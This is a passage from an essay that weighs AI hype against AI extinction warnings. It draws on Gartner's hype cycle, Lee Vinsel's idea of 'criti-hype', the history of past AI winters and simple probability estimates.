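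The consulting firm Gartner has a simpler model, the "hype cycle", in which a new technology rises to a peak of inflated expectations, falls into a "trough of disillusionment", and then climbs slowly to a plateau where people use it productively. Senator's 2026 paper puts generative AI just short of the peak. If the model were reliable, investors could use it to predict a crash and a recovery.

Gartner's hype cycle isn't very reliable. In 2016 the investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's lists since 2000 and found that very few of more than 200 technologies had followed the curve. More than fifty appeared on the lists for only one year. The Economist estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough after the early hype never recover. People remember the internet, which crashed and recovered,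 but forget the technologies that disappeared. The curve therefore gives little reason to expect either an AI crash or a recovery after one.

#### Criti-hype

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who teaches at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for hype spread by technology's critics. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* quotes him saying it's as if some critics take startups' press releases "and cover them with hellscapes". He argues that academics do this too, and have won grants for it since at least the 1990s. *Start Where the Pain Is*, from Critical Studies of Education & Technology, summarises a later essay in which he urged researchers to study technologies that are already hurting people.

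People now often apply the word to AI. The Vice podcast *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* discussed Vinsel's idea alongside fears that an AI might fire nuclear weapons or turn everyone into paperclips.

The Strategic Computing programme is a rare example of criti-hype apparently helping its target. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility opposed the programme because it would produce "killer robots", but military officers liked the idea of robots that could fight. Roland and Shiman write that the group's opposition made the programme more credible in the Pentagon. The group had also said that AI was full of hype and too unreliable to control weapons, but that criticism doesn't seem to have had the same effect.

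This is the best historical evidence for the weak form of the sales claim. But it is only one episode, and the buyer was unusual, because armies want dangerous machines in a way that hospitals and insurance companies mostly don't.

Vinsel's idea of criti-hype is most useful when a critic's only source on a technology's power is the people selling it. Someone who says that Facebook can control minds, for example, may only be repeating what Facebook tells advertisers. Extinction warnings fit the idea less well, because Turing, Wiener and Good gave theirs before AI companies existed, and a government institute has tested what the latest models can do to a computer network. A warning about a machine that works also looks exactly like criti-hype until someone tests the machine. People who feared atomic bombs in 1940 were accepting some physicists' most dramatic claims, and the bombs turned out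 to work.

### How far the comparison holds

Simon and Feigenbaum promised that AI would be useful, and the users of their systems found out when it wasn't. ALPAC could compare a machine's translation with a person's. Extinction warnings escape this discipline, because a quiet year is compatible with almost any estimate of the risk. Suppose you start at even odds between Hubinger's figure of 10% over a decade and a risk of practically zero. If the 10% were spread evenly over the decade, the chance of surviving five years would be about 95%, so after five quiet years your confidence in Hubinger's figure should be

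0.95 / (0.95 + 1) ≈ 49%

Critics are right to worry that AI researchers might exaggerate more when failure is hard to see, since some exaggerated even when it was obvious. The only remedy is to check the smaller predictions that the warnings depend on, such as what AI will be able to do and whether it will follow instructions.

Another difference is that Feigenbaum wanted the government to spend more on the kind of work he did, while many people who warn of extinction want it to slow the work down or stop it. A researcher who only wanted money would do better to copy Feigenbaum. Senator, who writes as an AI researcher worried about another winter, imagines fear of AI causing one, after a disaster leads to "onerous and overly-broad Government regulations" and a loss of research funding.

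Some people in AI copy Cooper. Their version of the argument in *The Fifth Generation* is that a rival will build superintelligence first, so we should hurry. In 2015 Altman's rival was Google, and companies now talk more about China. The proposal to build stayed the same when the rival changed, as it did with Kahn's plans. Cooper's example is a good reason to be suspicious when someone who wants to build AI describes a foreign threat, and to ask what they found when they visited. It is a much weaker reason to doubt someone who wants everyone to stop building it.

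Past winters can also suggest how likely the present boom is to disappoint. Machine translation, the general reasoning programs of the 1960s and expert systems all did. A simple rule due to Laplace estimates the chance of another failure after *n* failures in *n* attempts as

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

which gives 80% for three. That was a reasonable starting point in 2015 for someone who knew nothing else about AI. It is a poor guide now, because the rule ignores what today's systems have done, including proofs that a computer has checked. Investment is also much larger. Senator cites $252 billion of corporate investment in 2024, more than 80 times the 1985 figure after inflation. Investors could still lose a fortune, as they did on railways, but trains kept running after the railway companies went bankrupt.

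The history of neural networks poses problems for both sides. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a single-layer perceptron cannot learn some very simple distinctions, such as whether exactly one of two switches is on. Networks with more layers can, but nobody then had a good way to train them, and most researchers turned to other methods. Communications of the ACM reports that a standard 1983 textbook dismissed the approach in two sentences because no such program had met "with any degree of success", and that when the approach revived, people mostly called it machine learning and not AI. Today's language models are neural networks, and they talk and write as the Navy said the perceptron would about sixty years earlier.

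An AI winter can happen even when the underlying methods are sound, so a collapse in investment next year wouldn't show that today's methods were a dead end.

The textbooks also show that most AI experts can share a mistake for decades. This weakens arguments based on surveys in which researchers put the risk of extinction at 5%, and equally weakens arguments based on researchers who call the risk negligible. Even the researchers who were right about neural networks when most of the field had given up on them disagree about extinction. Hinton and Bengio are now frightened of it, while LeCun is not.
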